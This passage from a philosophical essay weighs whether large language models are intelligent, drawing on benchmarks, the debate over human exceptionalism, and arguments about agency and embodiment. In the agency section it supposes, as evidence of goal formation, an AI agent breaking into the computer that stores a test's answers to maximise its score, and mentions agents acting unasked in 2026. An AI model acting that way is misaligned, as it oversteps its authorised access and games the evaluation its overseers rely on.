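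Contamination cannot explain a correct solution that did not exist when the model was trained. The unit distance proof is the clearest case, since the published literature pointed to the opposite answer. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) mentions another, an Erdős problem about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Liam Price, an amateur, solved it with ChatGPT after it had been open for about 60 years. The model supplied the main idea, and leading mathematicians checked it. Such claims still need a careful literature search for earlier solutions.

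The models had read about the techniques they used, but mathematicians also learn techniques by reading. A critic who counts this as contamination would have to say the same of any test a mathematician passes.

### Tests built for novelty

Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, designed a test called ARC to measure it. In an ARC task, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, the first grids might show green outlines, and the second grids might show the same outlines filled in with yellow. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid. Each task has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't solve another.

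The second version, ARC-AGI-2, uses the same format with harder rules. The best models scored a few per cent when it came out in March 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% in February 2026. By then the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, was about to release a third version made of small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games.

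| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, while the Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's input. Managing the input matters in a long game because a network with fixed parameters can use an earlier discovery only if that discovery is still in its input.

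The foundation published both of Astra's scores on the same day, so the 37-point gap does not reflect progress by the model. The gap suggests that many of the failures on the Standard harness came from poor access to earlier information rather than an inability to work out the games. The Standard score is the right one for comparing models. The higher score measures Astra combined with OpenAI's software, and the foundation does not claim that this score shows that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

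Earlier predictions that LLMs could not handle such games at all are now hard to defend. It is less certain how well the scores measure learning from scratch. The games used for scoring are not public, so developers cannot simply train on the answers, but once they know the format they can train models on thousands of similar games. A high score six months after release is therefore weaker evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar problems than the same score on the first day would have been.

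Hector Zenil of King's College London thinks that puzzles like ARC test whether a system behaves like a human, which would not necessarily make it intelligent. In an interview with Nautilus, he describes a test that his team published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. It measures how well a system can compress data into a short rule and use the rule to predict what comes next. The digits of pi, for instance, look random, but a short program can produce them, and an ideal predictor would detect this. LLMs did badly as the sequences became more complex, and some newer models did worse than older ones. Zenil concludes that LLMs patch together things they have seen before and can't do anything new once these run out.

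Zenil concludes more than his test supports. He set out to measure superintelligence, which he defines as flawless and superhuman, so people would fail too, and a low score is compatible with a great deal of ordinary intelligence. He says that LLMs compress a model of the world and can do "some very basic abstract reasoning", and that the test left him more sympathetic to researchers who expect intelligence to come from pattern matching and more data. He attributes the recent mathematical proofs to LLMs connected to symbolic systems, which are programs that work by explicit logical rules. That may be true of some of the proofs, but OpenAI says that a general-purpose model produced the unit distance proof without special machinery.

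Some research problems also have no rule to discover or proof to check. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two AI papers that were unpublished, so the agents could not have seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Repeating one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, the results fit a plausible explanation of where LLMs do best. Reinforcement learning works well when software can check an answer, as it can for many problems in mathematics and programming, but no program can check whether a research paper has asked the right question or drawn an interesting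 conclusion.

### Jagged intelligence

Mitchell uses the term "jagged intelligence" for this combination of excellent results on some problems and surprising failures on similar ones. She adds that the failures have persisted as the systems have improved. That is true of the general pattern, but many individual failures have disappeared. A reasoning model can count the r's in "strawberry", and GPT-5.4 rarely makes a mistake when lining up a thousand people. Researchers now often have to make the problems much longer or more open-ended to find new failures. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a fundamental problem.

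A model's failures do not cancel its successes on unfamiliar problems. If a chess player beats a grandmaster and then forgets how to castle, the lapse is puzzling, but the win still has to be explained. Jaggedness could mean that a model has no intelligence, only a large collection of tricks that sometimes fail. This explains the ruler in the photographs of skin lesions very well, but it explains a new proof, or success at games whose rules the model had to discover, less well, because a trick that works on problems unlike the ones it came from is hard to distinguish from an ability.

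The failures are better taken as a reason to infer less intelligence from a high score. Functional intelligence requires success across many situations, and an equivalent rewording changes the situation very little. If a model solves a problem in one wording and fails in another, its ability is narrower than the first answer suggested. GPT-4.1, one of the smaller or less recent models that Jiang and Zhai tested, answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly for lines of 1,024 people, but got both versions right in only 56.8% of the pairs it could be scored on. The second figure is a better measure of what it could reliably do. These failures do not place LLMs below people overall, since LLMs also solve problems that almost no person can.

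The errors also suggest that LLMs differ in kind from people. A person who can decode a cipher with a shift of 13 can nearly always decode one with a shift of 12, and the meaning of the message makes little difference to someone who works through it letter by letter. LLMs were very sensitive to both the shift and the meaning, which makes sense for systems that began by learning to predict text. McCoy and colleagues therefore recommend treating them as a distinct type of system and not testing them as if they were people. Their view fits well with Chilson and Schwitzgebel's idea of strange intelligence. It also has a practical advantage over the other two views, because someone who knows how a system was trained can predict some of its failures, as McCoy and colleagues did.

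## The charge that denial rests on human exceptionalism

Some people conclude that an LLM lacks intelligence when it miscounts the letters in a word, though nobody concludes this about a mathematician who makes the same mistake. Defenders of LLMs often attribute this difference to human exceptionalism, the view that humans differ in kind from everything else in intelligence. They charge critics with assuming this view instead of arguing for it, and with letting it determine how they interpret the evidence.

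Human exceptionalism is a belief about the world. It may be true, and some philosophers openly defend it. Four related terms describe habits of judgement:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropocentric bias | Judging a non-human system by standards that favour human ways of doing things, without good reason | Rating fish by how they handle jars and mazes, and ignoring their memory for places in open water |
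| Anthropodenial | Ruling out in advance that an animal has a human-like mental trait, whatever it does | Calling every new tool that a crow makes an instinct |
| Anthropofabulation | Comparing an animal or machine with an exaggerated picture of what people do | Faulting a chatbot for stock phrases, as if people rarely used them |
| AI effect | No longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it | Dropping chess from the list after Deep Blue |

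The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the term "anthropodenial", and the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation". Gilestro applies both terms to LLMs. He also quotes the usual summary of the AI effect, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which people credit to the computer scientist Larry Tesler.

People can deny that LLMs are intelligent without believing that humans are exceptional. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, more researchers called ants intelligent than called LLM-based chatbots intelligent, and anyone who said this of ants but not of chatbots does not think that only humans are intelligent. Pothos and Widdows reject any difference in kind between human intelligence and that of many animals, yet they see chatbots as limited by having no body and no apparent awareness. Critics would have to accuse such people of favouring living things, which is a different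 bias and needs its own evidence.

### Two objections that Turing answered

Pothos and Widdows trace the belief that only humans can reason to Genesis and to Aristotle, who wrote that some animals have habits but only humans have reason. From the third century to the nineteenth, European schools taught logic with the tree of Porphyry, a diagram that sorts things step by step and arrives at humans as the rational animals.

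In 1950, Turing considered a religious version of this belief, which he called the theological objection. It holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and that God gave souls to people but not to animals or machines. Turing rejected this, but replied in theological terms that an all-powerful God could give a soul to an elephant, presumably along with a better brain, and could do the same for a machine. This reply shows at most that a thinking machine is possible. A believer can still ask how anyone would know that God had given a particular machine a soul. *God, souls, and Turing* defends the objection as stronger than Turing and most later readers supposed.

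Turing called another response the "heads in the sand" objection: it would be dreadful if machines could think, so let us hope that they can't. He said people seldom put it this openly, but he thought it affects most of us because we like to believe we are superior to the rest of creation. He expected the feeling to be strongest in intellectual people, who value thinking most. He thought the objection called for consolation rather than refutation. He added that people who hold this objection or the previous one "would probably not be interested in any criteria".

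Turing was making one claim about motives and another about evidence. Present-day versions of the charge often mix the two, and add an argument from history. There are three arguments to separate:

- **Consistency:** critics reach different verdicts on people and machines from the same evidence, without a relevant difference.
- **Debunking:** critics deny that LLMs are intelligent because they want humans to be special.
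- **Induction:** people had to withdraw earlier denials about animals and machines, so they will probably have to withdraw this one.

### Different verdicts on the same evidence

The consistency argument takes a reason for denying that LLMs are intelligent and applies it to people. If the reason would also rule out human intelligence, it isn't good enough. For example, the objection that an LLM "only knows what was in its training data" also applies to most of what a student knows about ancient Rome. The critic can reply by pointing out a relevant difference between LLMs and people, as Maudlin does when he appeals to where LLMs come from.

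Mistakes are a good test of this argument because people make so many. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People readily answer two, although Noah built the ark. Psychologists infer that the familiar question triggered an answer before people had checked the details, not that these people can't reason.

LLMs have made a similar mistake with an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on his injured son says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some LLMs still gave that answer when users changed the story so that the mother had died in the crash. One person took this as a sign that AI was capable only of "pure regurgitation". But the surgeon mistake alone doesn't show that LLMs can't reason, any more than the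 Moses mistake shows that people can't.

But a critic may have more evidence than a single mistake. Someone who misses the error about Moses will usually see it when asked to read the question again, and few people who can work out who stands in front of whom would do much worse because some statements said "behind". Relevant differences between people and LLMs include how often they fail, on what kinds of question, and whether they recover. Hussain and colleagues, who want people and LLMs held to the same standards, accept research on specific weaknesses of this kind. They object to critics who treat an elementary error as enough to discredit an LLM and forget how many fallacies and illusions people are prone to.

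Some critics could escape the charge of inconsistency by defining cognition as something only humans have. Hussain and colleagues accept that this is logically valid but think it needlessly restrictive. Researchers found it useful to extend words such as "emotion" and "self-awareness" from people to other animals, and might find it useful to apply other such words to machines. The definition also makes the denial that LLMs have cognition uninformative, because it adds nothing to the fact that they aren't human.

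Even when the consistency argument succeeds, it removes only one reason for denying that LLMs are intelligent. The denial might still be true for another reason.

### Unfair tests

Researchers can also apply unequal standards when they design experiments. Millière and Rathkopf describe one form of anthropocentric bias in tests of LLMs, which they call auxiliary oversight, as the assumption that a failure always shows that the model lacks the ability being tested. When psychologists test people, they allow that someone may succeed by luck or fail despite having the ability. According to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers testing LLMs almost always allow only for lucky success.

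Their clearest example concerns sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty." In one experiment, people were better than language models at choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are" in such sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the test sentences. When Andrew Lampinen gave LLMs a few examples first in 2023, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

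This is more convincing than a general accusation of bias because Lampinen found an unfair difference, removed it and measured what happened, without guessing anyone's motives. Researchers face the same problem with animals. An animal that ignores a mark on its face in a mirror may not recognise itself, or it may not care about the mark.

Millière and Rathkopf call the other form of bias mechanistic chauvinism, which is treating any difference between an LLM's method and ours as proof that the LLM lacks the ability, however well it performs. Suppose a model learns a general way to add that no person uses. Millière and Rathkopf would call it competent at addition. They would not say that of a system that only looks up memorised sums in a table, because it couldn't add numbers missing from the table.

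Humans are the only undisputed examples of beings that think with language, so one might object that we have no other standard. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start with human abilities, but they think these should guide the search without becoming requirements. They quote the philosopher Elliott Sober's advice that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". Sceptics can still make their case on these terms. When McCoy and colleagues showed that GPT-4 decoded probable sentences better than improbable ones, they were testing how general its method was, which is what Millière and Rathkopf think matters.

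### The wish to be special

Turing's remark about intellectual people explains a belief by a motive, but having a motive for a belief doesn't make it false. For example, a father who badly wants his daughter to be innocent of a crime may be right that she is innocent.

Knowing the motive can still affect how much weight we give to someone's opinion. Suppose a respected colleague says that LLMs are not intelligent. Her opinion is evidence for this only if

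$$P(\text{she denies it} \mid \text{LLMs are not intelligent}) > P(\text{she denies it} \mid \text{LLMs are intelligent})$$

If pride would make an expert deny that large language models are intelligent whether or not they are, her opinion is not evidence either way. We can still check her arguments without knowing why she made them. Showing that pride motivates a view can therefore reduce the weight of intuitions and expert opinion, but it does not weaken an argument or an experiment.

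Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for explaining away an LLM's apparent thoughts. The debunking explanation must compete with the original one, and it must be better. The same conditions apply to explaining away a critic's denial. A critic may have both a wish to be special and good evidence, so the two don't necessarily compete. People can also have motives for the opposite belief. A company that sells LLMs benefits if customers think they are intelligent, and so does a researcher whose career depends on them.

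The psychologists Santoro and Monin looked for signs of such a motive in experiments with nearly 5,000 people. They distinguished human attributes that people think AI shares, such as logic, memory and language, from those that people regard as distinctively human, such as humour, personality and beliefs. According to Stanford's business school, about 800 people in the main experiment read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about trees, then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings.

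Santoro and Monin call this result the "AI effect", but it differs from the older idea of the same name, that people discount whatever machines can do. If people had done that here, logic and language should have received lower ratings, and they did not. The participants also rated what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence. The results therefore show that news about AI leads people to emphasise what still sets them apart, but not that it makes them misjudge how intelligent AI systems are. The experiments took place before ChatGPT made LLMs widely known, so people who now use chatbots every day might react differently.

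Other researchers change only the label on a work. In 2023, Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-generated pictures, labelling each one at random as made by a person or an AI. People rated the pictures as more beautiful, more profound and worth more when they thought a person had made them. That is a bias in the sense that the label alone changed the ratings. But people may reasonably care who made a work of art, just as they care whether a friend or a computer wrote a birthday message. The same effect would be harder to defend in judgements of a mathematical proof. A direct test of the charge would give experts identical solutions with different labels and ask how much intelligence each one required.

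There is also mixed evidence about trust. Hussain and colleagues cite algorithm aversion, the tendency to rely on human advisers even when an algorithm does as well or better. But Jennifer Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people estimating quantities often gave more weight to advice if they thought it came from an algorithm. Neither finding is much evidence of whether people consider the algorithm intelligent.

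Other research describes the opposite bias, anthropomorphism: attributing human mental traits to something on insufficient evidence. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, describe it as automatic and unconscious even in people with advanced technical knowledge. They analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms are common and increasing in work on LLMs. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines have social and emotional skills, people attribute humanlike minds to them. People may then see human employees as less human and treat them worse.

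The two biases can both come from assuming that researchers should evaluate LLMs with tests designed for people, an assumption Ibrahim and Cheng criticise. Someone may make it because an LLM seems so human, and then judge the LLM unfairly when it fails a test that suits people better.

### Denials that people withdrew, and some they didn't

The inductive argument relies on earlier mistakes about other minds. Gilestro gives the example of New Caledonian crows, which make hooked tools, bend wire to reach food and use one tool to fetch another. Sceptics attributed such behaviour first to instinct, then to conditioned reflexes, and then to an adaptation for one kind of task. Most researchers took decades to accept that crows reason about causes.

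Bees are a more surprising example because their brains have only about a million neurons. In a 2017 experiment by Loukola and colleagues, bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. When they had to do it alone, they rolled the closest ball, not the more distant one they had seen the other bee move. So they had learned something about the task and weren't just copying movements. Gilestro, whose laboratory studies insect cognition, declares a professional interest in this case.

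These cases are a good reason to take surprising behaviour seriously, but they are weak evidence of how often sceptics are wrong. Suppose sceptics have denied intelligence in 100 cases and were right in 80. A historian who collected only the denials they later withdrew would find 20, all of them wrong. To estimate how likely the denial about LLMs is to be wrong, we would have to count the correct denials too.

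Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, became famous in the early 1900s for answering sums by tapping his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed in his abilities, and a commission of experts found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans usually gave the right number of taps only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer. Questioners made a tiny, involuntary movement when he reached the right number, and Hans had learned to notice it and stop, instead of working out the sum.

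The chatbot ELIZA fooled people with little more than stock questions, and no one has had to withdraw the claim that it didn't think. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had a secretary who had watched him work on the program for months. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private. The tendency to see thought in simple programs is now called the Eliza effect.

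Turing warned against careless induction in the other direction. A man who has seen thousands of machines, each useful only for one narrow purpose, may conclude that all machines are like that. Turing compared him with English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The warning also applies to inferences from crows to LLMs. De Waal argued that when two related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest explanation is that they have similar motives. LLMs aren't related to us, and their training on human writing gives them another reason to resemble us, one that doesn't apply to crows that bend wire.

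### When changing the test is reasonable

A machine's success sometimes shows that the old test was poor. Critics then have good reason to choose a harder one, even though the AI effect makes it look as if they can never lose because they can always do this. Bengio and Conitzer, in *What do Large Language Models tell us about ourselves?*, give the example of Deep Blue, which showed that a computer can play superb chess by searching efficiently through a huge number of possible moves. The same technique is useless for recognising people in a photograph of a crowd. Anyone who had thought a machine would need general intelligence to win at chess had good reason to change their mind.

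In that case, people could say what the old test had missed without relying on the fact that a machine had passed it. The change would be an evasion if their only objection to chess was that a computer had won. The Turing test is somewhere between the two. Gilestro points out that people who had regarded it as a meaningful threshold later described it as a test of imitation, fluency or deception. But the results also gave them a reason to do so, because GPT-4.5's success depended so heavily on its persona.

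It is also easy to accuse the wrong people of moving the goalposts. Gilestro admits that many philosophers rejected the Turing test long before any machine passed it. If one critic proposes a test and another dismisses the result, they disagree, but neither has changed their standard. To show that someone has, we need to compare what they said before and after the machine succeeded.

In July 2024, Bengio and Conitzer remarked that nobody was checking the morning news for the next great insight from an LLM, and took this as some evidence that LLMs might only be parroting people. The unit distance proof has since made that evidence much weaker. Bengio and Conitzer themselves left the question open, and thought the difference between LLMs and people might be only one of degree.

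They also concluded that, since fairly simple techniques can produce fluent and often sensible text, much of what people say, and even some of the reasoning behind it, may be automatic. This corrects the exaggerated picture of human thought that Buckner complained about. It narrows the gap between people and LLMs by lowering our estimate of people, so it gives no new reason to think LLMs can do more than we had supposed.

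### Morgan's canon and Ockham's razor

Sceptics about animal minds often appeal to Morgan's canon, which the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan stated in 1894. Under this rule, we should not explain behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Morgan watched his dog Tony learn to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Tony put his head through the railings in many places until he happened to lift the latch, and he needed many more attempts to do it reliably. Trial and error was therefore enough to explain his success, even though he looked as if he understood how latches work.

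The canon favours a lower explanation only if that explanation works. Memorised text or a collection of local rules sounds lower than reasoning, which seems to favour critics of LLMs, but memorised answers can't explain the unit distance proof. "Matrix multiplication" doesn't qualify as a lower explanation, because it doesn't name a simpler ability that could replace reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues add that simplicity decides between two explanations only if they are equally good in other respects, such as how well they predict new behaviour.

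Morgan later explained that his canon allows behaviour to be explained by a higher faculty if there is independent evidence that the animal has it. For LLMs, researchers can look for such evidence inside the network, as they did with Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about the state capital. The canon therefore favours neither side in general, but it supports the sceptic about a particular ability when a simpler explanation fits both the successes and the failures.

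Gilestro turns simplicity against the sceptics with Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't assume more things exist than we need to. Someone who says that an LLM only mimics intelligence implies that real intelligence has a further property, $E$, that the LLM lacks. Gilestro argues that sceptics often treat $E$ as something that makes no difference to anything we could observe. In symbols,

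$$P(B, M \mid I, E) = P(B, M \mid I, \neg E)$$

Here $I$ means that the system is functionally intelligent, $B$ is the evidence from its behaviour, and $M$ is the evidence about its mechanism. Since the evidence is equally likely whether or not the system has $E$, we cannot determine from observation whether it does. Gilestro compares $E$ to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once proposed to explain fire and later abandoned. Electrons are also invisible, but physicists can measure their effects.

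This is a serious problem for anyone who claims that LLMs lack a property whose absence has no consequences. Many critics do expect consequences. Mirzadeh and colleagues expected models without genuine reasoning to be misled by irrelevant clauses, and many were. Searle comes closer to having this problem, because the Chinese room gives perfect answers. He could reply that he didn't invent understanding to save his conclusion, since each of us knows from our own case what it is like to understand a sentence. But that reply concerns understanding, and $I$ in the formula stands for functional intelligence.

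### The mimicry trap

Gilestro combines these complaints in what he calls the mimicry trap, which has three elements. An observer believes in advance that a certain kind of being can't have some capacity. A being of that kind then does something that would count as evidence of the capacity in anyone else. The observer preserves the original belief by reclassifying what it did as imitation, contamination or surface pattern-matching. Each element can be reasonable by itself, but the combination becomes a trap when no possible evidence could change the observer's mind.

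He proposes seven tests for recognising it:

| Test | Question for the sceptic | How much a failure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | What evidence would change your mind? | One failure is enough |
| Invisible absence | Is the missing quality something nobody could observe? | One failure is enough |
| Ontological precedence | Does your conclusion follow just from what kind of thing this is? | One failure is enough |
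| Consistency | Would you apply this standard to people? | Only as part of a pattern |
| Goalposts | Did you change the criteria after something met them? | Only as part of a pattern |
| Mechanism | Do you object to how it does the task rather than to what it does? | Only as part of a pattern |
| Contamination | Does learning count against it but not against people? | Only as part of a pattern |

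Gilestro's main historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who was writing accomplished poetry in her early teens. Defenders of slavery claimed that Africans were intellectually inferior, and in 1772 Boston printers refused to publish her because they didn't believe she had written the poems. According to Gilestro, eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her. Some historians doubt that this meeting happened, but her 1773 book contains a statement by eighteen men that she was the author.

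Even that didn't persuade everyone. Thomas Jefferson wrote, "Religion, indeed, has produced a Phillis Wheatley; but it could not produce a poet." He named no technical faults that a better poem could have avoided. Gilestro concludes that no poem could have changed his mind, because his verdict came from what he believed about Africans. Others held her education against her, as if it showed she had only absorbed what she read.

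Gilestro cautions that the comparison is "purely structural". The wrongs done to enslaved Africans are not comparable with anything at stake in the dispute about LLMs, and he doesn't use the history as proof that today's sceptics are mistaken. This caveat matters for the argument as well as for decency, because Wheatley was a human being and no difference between her and white poets had any bearing on whether she could write poetry. LLMs differ from people in architecture, training and origin. These differences may turn out not to matter, but unlike Jefferson, a critic who cites them has a real question to investigate.

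The three elements don't establish a mistake by themselves, as the case of Clever Hans shows. Scientists had good reason to believe that horses can't do arithmetic, saw a horse apparently doing it, and reclassified his performance as something else. But their reclassification could be tested, because Pfungst's explanation predicted when Hans would fail. If Hans had answered correctly when no one present knew the answer, Pfungst would have been wrong. Gilestro allows for such cases by asking whether evidence could change the sceptic's mind.

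It is more doubtful that failing the test of ontological precedence is always enough. If we know that a system is Block's look-up table, we can correctly deny that it is intelligent, whatever it outputs. Gilestro could answer that we would be relying on evidence about its mechanism, not on prejudice against tables. But critics of LLMs can often give the same answer, and we then have to examine whether they are right about the mechanism.

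These tests are more useful because they apply to believers as well as sceptics. A defender of LLMs who blames every failure on the prompt, the tokenizer or the harness has also made their belief immune to evidence.

### A disputed case: which news to trust

Gilestro also applies his tests to a recent experiment on judging news outlets. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, an early version of the study, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three LLMs homepage text from 2,302 news sites and asked them to classify each site as reliable or unreliable. They then compared the models' answers with those of experts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. A later version, *The Simulation of Judgment in LLMs*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and covered six models. Gilestro reports that it also included people without special expertise, who did no better than chance.

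According to Gilestro, the LLMs agreed with the experts 85–97% of the time, yet the paper described their performance as "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. The paper attributed the models' answers to associations between words, and said that the people had used "different and less consistent indicators". Gilestro regards this as a double standard because the LLMs did much better than the people, who failed, yet the paper accused only the LLMs of simulating judgement.

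The models look less accurate in the early version, where the range of 85–97% covers only the sites that the experts considered unreliable. A program that called every site unreliable would score 100% on those. GPT-4o mini also called 33% of the reliable sites unreliable, so its average success rate for the two groups was between 76% and 82%, which is still far better than chance.

The errors also give some support to the claim about word associations. All three models were more likely to misjudge a reliable site if it leaned to the right. When they listed the homepage words that had influenced them, they often chose politically charged ones such as "trump" and "deep state" for unreliable sites. These lists are weak evidence, because an LLM's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, as Claude's account of its addition was. The uneven errors don't depend on such accounts, and they suggest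 that the models relied partly on political tone, though a person might do that too.

Loru and colleagues therefore have a reasonable point if they mean that high agreement doesn't show that a model has checked anything. In the basic test, though, the models couldn't check anything because they saw only a homepage. Loru and colleagues acknowledge that a homepage may not reveal an outlet's corrections policy or editorial standards, which NewsGuard considers. Failing to verify under those conditions is weak evidence of what a model would do with access to the web.

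Gilestro is also too harsh in treating the study as a clear case of a claim that no evidence could refute. Researchers could test the claim by rewriting the homepage of a reliable outlet in a sensational style, without changing any facts, and adding a record of the outlet's corrections. If the models' ratings changed with the style but not with the record, Loru and colleagues would have good evidence for their explanation. If people's ratings did the same, it would be inconsistent to say that only the people were exercising judgement.

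### How far the charge reaches

Gilestro is most confident that some arguments against LLM intelligence provide no way to specify what evidence would count against them, and that people have argued in the same way about animals and other people. He considers his claim that the burden of proof has shifted more contestable. He says denial was a sensible starting point when artificial systems showed few signs of intelligence. Now that researchers have found world models and general procedures inside networks, he thinks anyone who denies outright that LLMs are intelligent needs a positive argument.

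He does not object to people who remain undecided if they say which question they are undecided about. He also does not claim that the shift proves LLMs are intelligent. People who say LLMs are intelligent also need a positive argument, and the fact that others deny it for bad reasons does not provide one.

The charge can therefore rule out weak arguments, expose unfair comparisons and reduce our trust in intuitions about what machines could never do. It does not rebut a critic who names an ability, explains why intelligence requires it and reports a fair test that LLMs fail. A critic who doubts GPT-5.4's grasp of "in front of" and "behind" because of its results on reworded lists would have the same doubt about a person with those results, even if the critic also likes to think of humans as special.

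## Agency, a body and reason as requirements for intelligence

Some critics accept everything LLMs have achieved but still deny that LLMs are intelligent, because they think intelligence requires more than solving problems. It might also require goals of one's own, a living body, or the ability to respond to reasons or judge which goals are worth having. Anyone who proposes such a requirement has to explain why it is part of intelligence and what it implies for animals, infants and people with disabilities, as well as for machines.

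### Goals of one's own

Will Conner, a Daily Nous commenter who calls himself a novice in these matters, finds one version of the agency requirement plausible. In this version, a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively. The ability to change goals matters because someone without it would cope badly with anything unforeseen. For example, a chess player who notices that the building is on fire stops trying to win, while a chess program keeps playing.

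Chen and his co-authors accept that LLMs don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only after a user gives them a task. They compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, treated as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. They think such an oracle would be intelligent, and conclude that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They add that people may confuse intelligence with autonomy because humans have both, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility.

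Conner replies that he would ask a student for much more argument. Explaining how people might confuse autonomy with intelligence does not show that intelligence is possible without autonomy. The oracle is more useful because it is meant as a counterexample, but too little is known about how it works. Block's look-up table also gives good answers only when someone asks, and it isn't intelligent. If the oracle instead works out its answers, it presumably sets itself goals along the way, such as proving a lemma before the theorem. The example therefore makes it plausible that an intelligent system need not decide when to start, but not that it can lack goals.

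Some people with brain injuries also seem to have lost their initiative but kept their intelligence. Neurologists have described patients with damage deep in the brain who hardly ever begin anything, and may sit idle for hours, but who do well on intelligence tests when someone prompts them. Animals easily pass the test of initiative, since a crow, for example, looks for food without being told to.

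It is less clear whether current systems lack agency. Conner thinks his requirement would exclude LLMs even in principle, which may be true of a network that only answers prompts. But in 2026, AI agents took actions that nobody had asked for. Suppose a user tells an agent to get the highest possible score on a test, and the agent breaks into the computer that stores the answers. The agent met an obstacle, formed a goal the user had never mentioned and pursued it, which is close to what Conner asks for. The break-in could also be a blunder, as when a robot vacuum cleaner falls down the stairs. Researchers can tell the difference by blocking the agent's route and watching whether it finds another way to the same result.

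Even if it does, it is serving the goal the user gave it. A stricter requirement would be to have an ultimate goal that nobody else supplied. But evolution gave people hunger and fear, and parents and teachers supplied many of their other aims, so humans might fail that requirement too. People may differ from language models in what they can do with the aims they receive, including rejecting them.

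In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Simon Goldstein argues for another limit on agency. He claims that any next-word predictor will give probabilities that contradict one another. Suppose an LLM gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and, when asked separately, gives no rain a probability of 0.5. By its own estimates, 60p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 50p is fair for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it spends £1.10 and gets back £1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Goldstein also argues that an LLM's preferences will be circular. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink it started with.

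If he is right, no pure next-word predictor can be a perfect agent. But people also give different probabilities when a question is worded differently, and we don't conclude that they have no goals or beliefs.

### A body

Dmitrijs Kravcenko, in *§99 of Magnifica Humanitas and the Failure of Moral Imagination*, describes a tradition holding that nothing can understand without a body. He traces it to Aristotle, Thomas Aquinas, the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, and Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of early AI. On this view, a mind is the form of a living, vulnerable and social body, not a computation that could run anywhere.

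A body might matter for several reasons. One is its role in development. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, emphasises that human intelligence grows through sensations, emotions and dealings with other people. A child learns what "heavy" means partly by failing to lift things. A vulnerable body also gives its owner something at stake. An animal that can starve or poison itself has a reason to care which berries are safe to eat. Finally, Conner thinks many people consider a body necessary for intelligence because they think general intelligence involves receiving feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it.

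Chen and his co-authors call the requirement for a body an anthropocentric bias that people apply only to AI. They argue that we would call a brain in a vat intelligent, as well as a disembodied alien that talked to us by radio. They also point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that this did not make him less intelligent. They conclude that the ability to move is separate from general intelligence.

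Conner finds the charge of bias unfair, because no serious expert he knows of requires a human body, and many are happy to call some molluscs intelligent. He adds that the alien and the brain in the vat are examples of intelligence, while the argument is about general intelligence, which may require more. Hawking was an embodied human being who made his own decisions with the help of technology. One could add that he was 21 when doctors diagnosed his illness, so he had already learned about the world in the usual way. His case counts against the view that an intelligent being must be able to move about, but not against any of the three reasons above.

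The brain in the vat has a similar weakness. If surgeons took it from an adult, it has had decades of bodily experience. If it grew in the vat without any input, it probably would not have learned anything. The alien is a better example because it never had a body, but someone who thinks bodiless minds are impossible will deny that such an alien could exist. Our readiness to imagine one is only weak evidence that it could, since people can also imagine things that turn out to be impossible.

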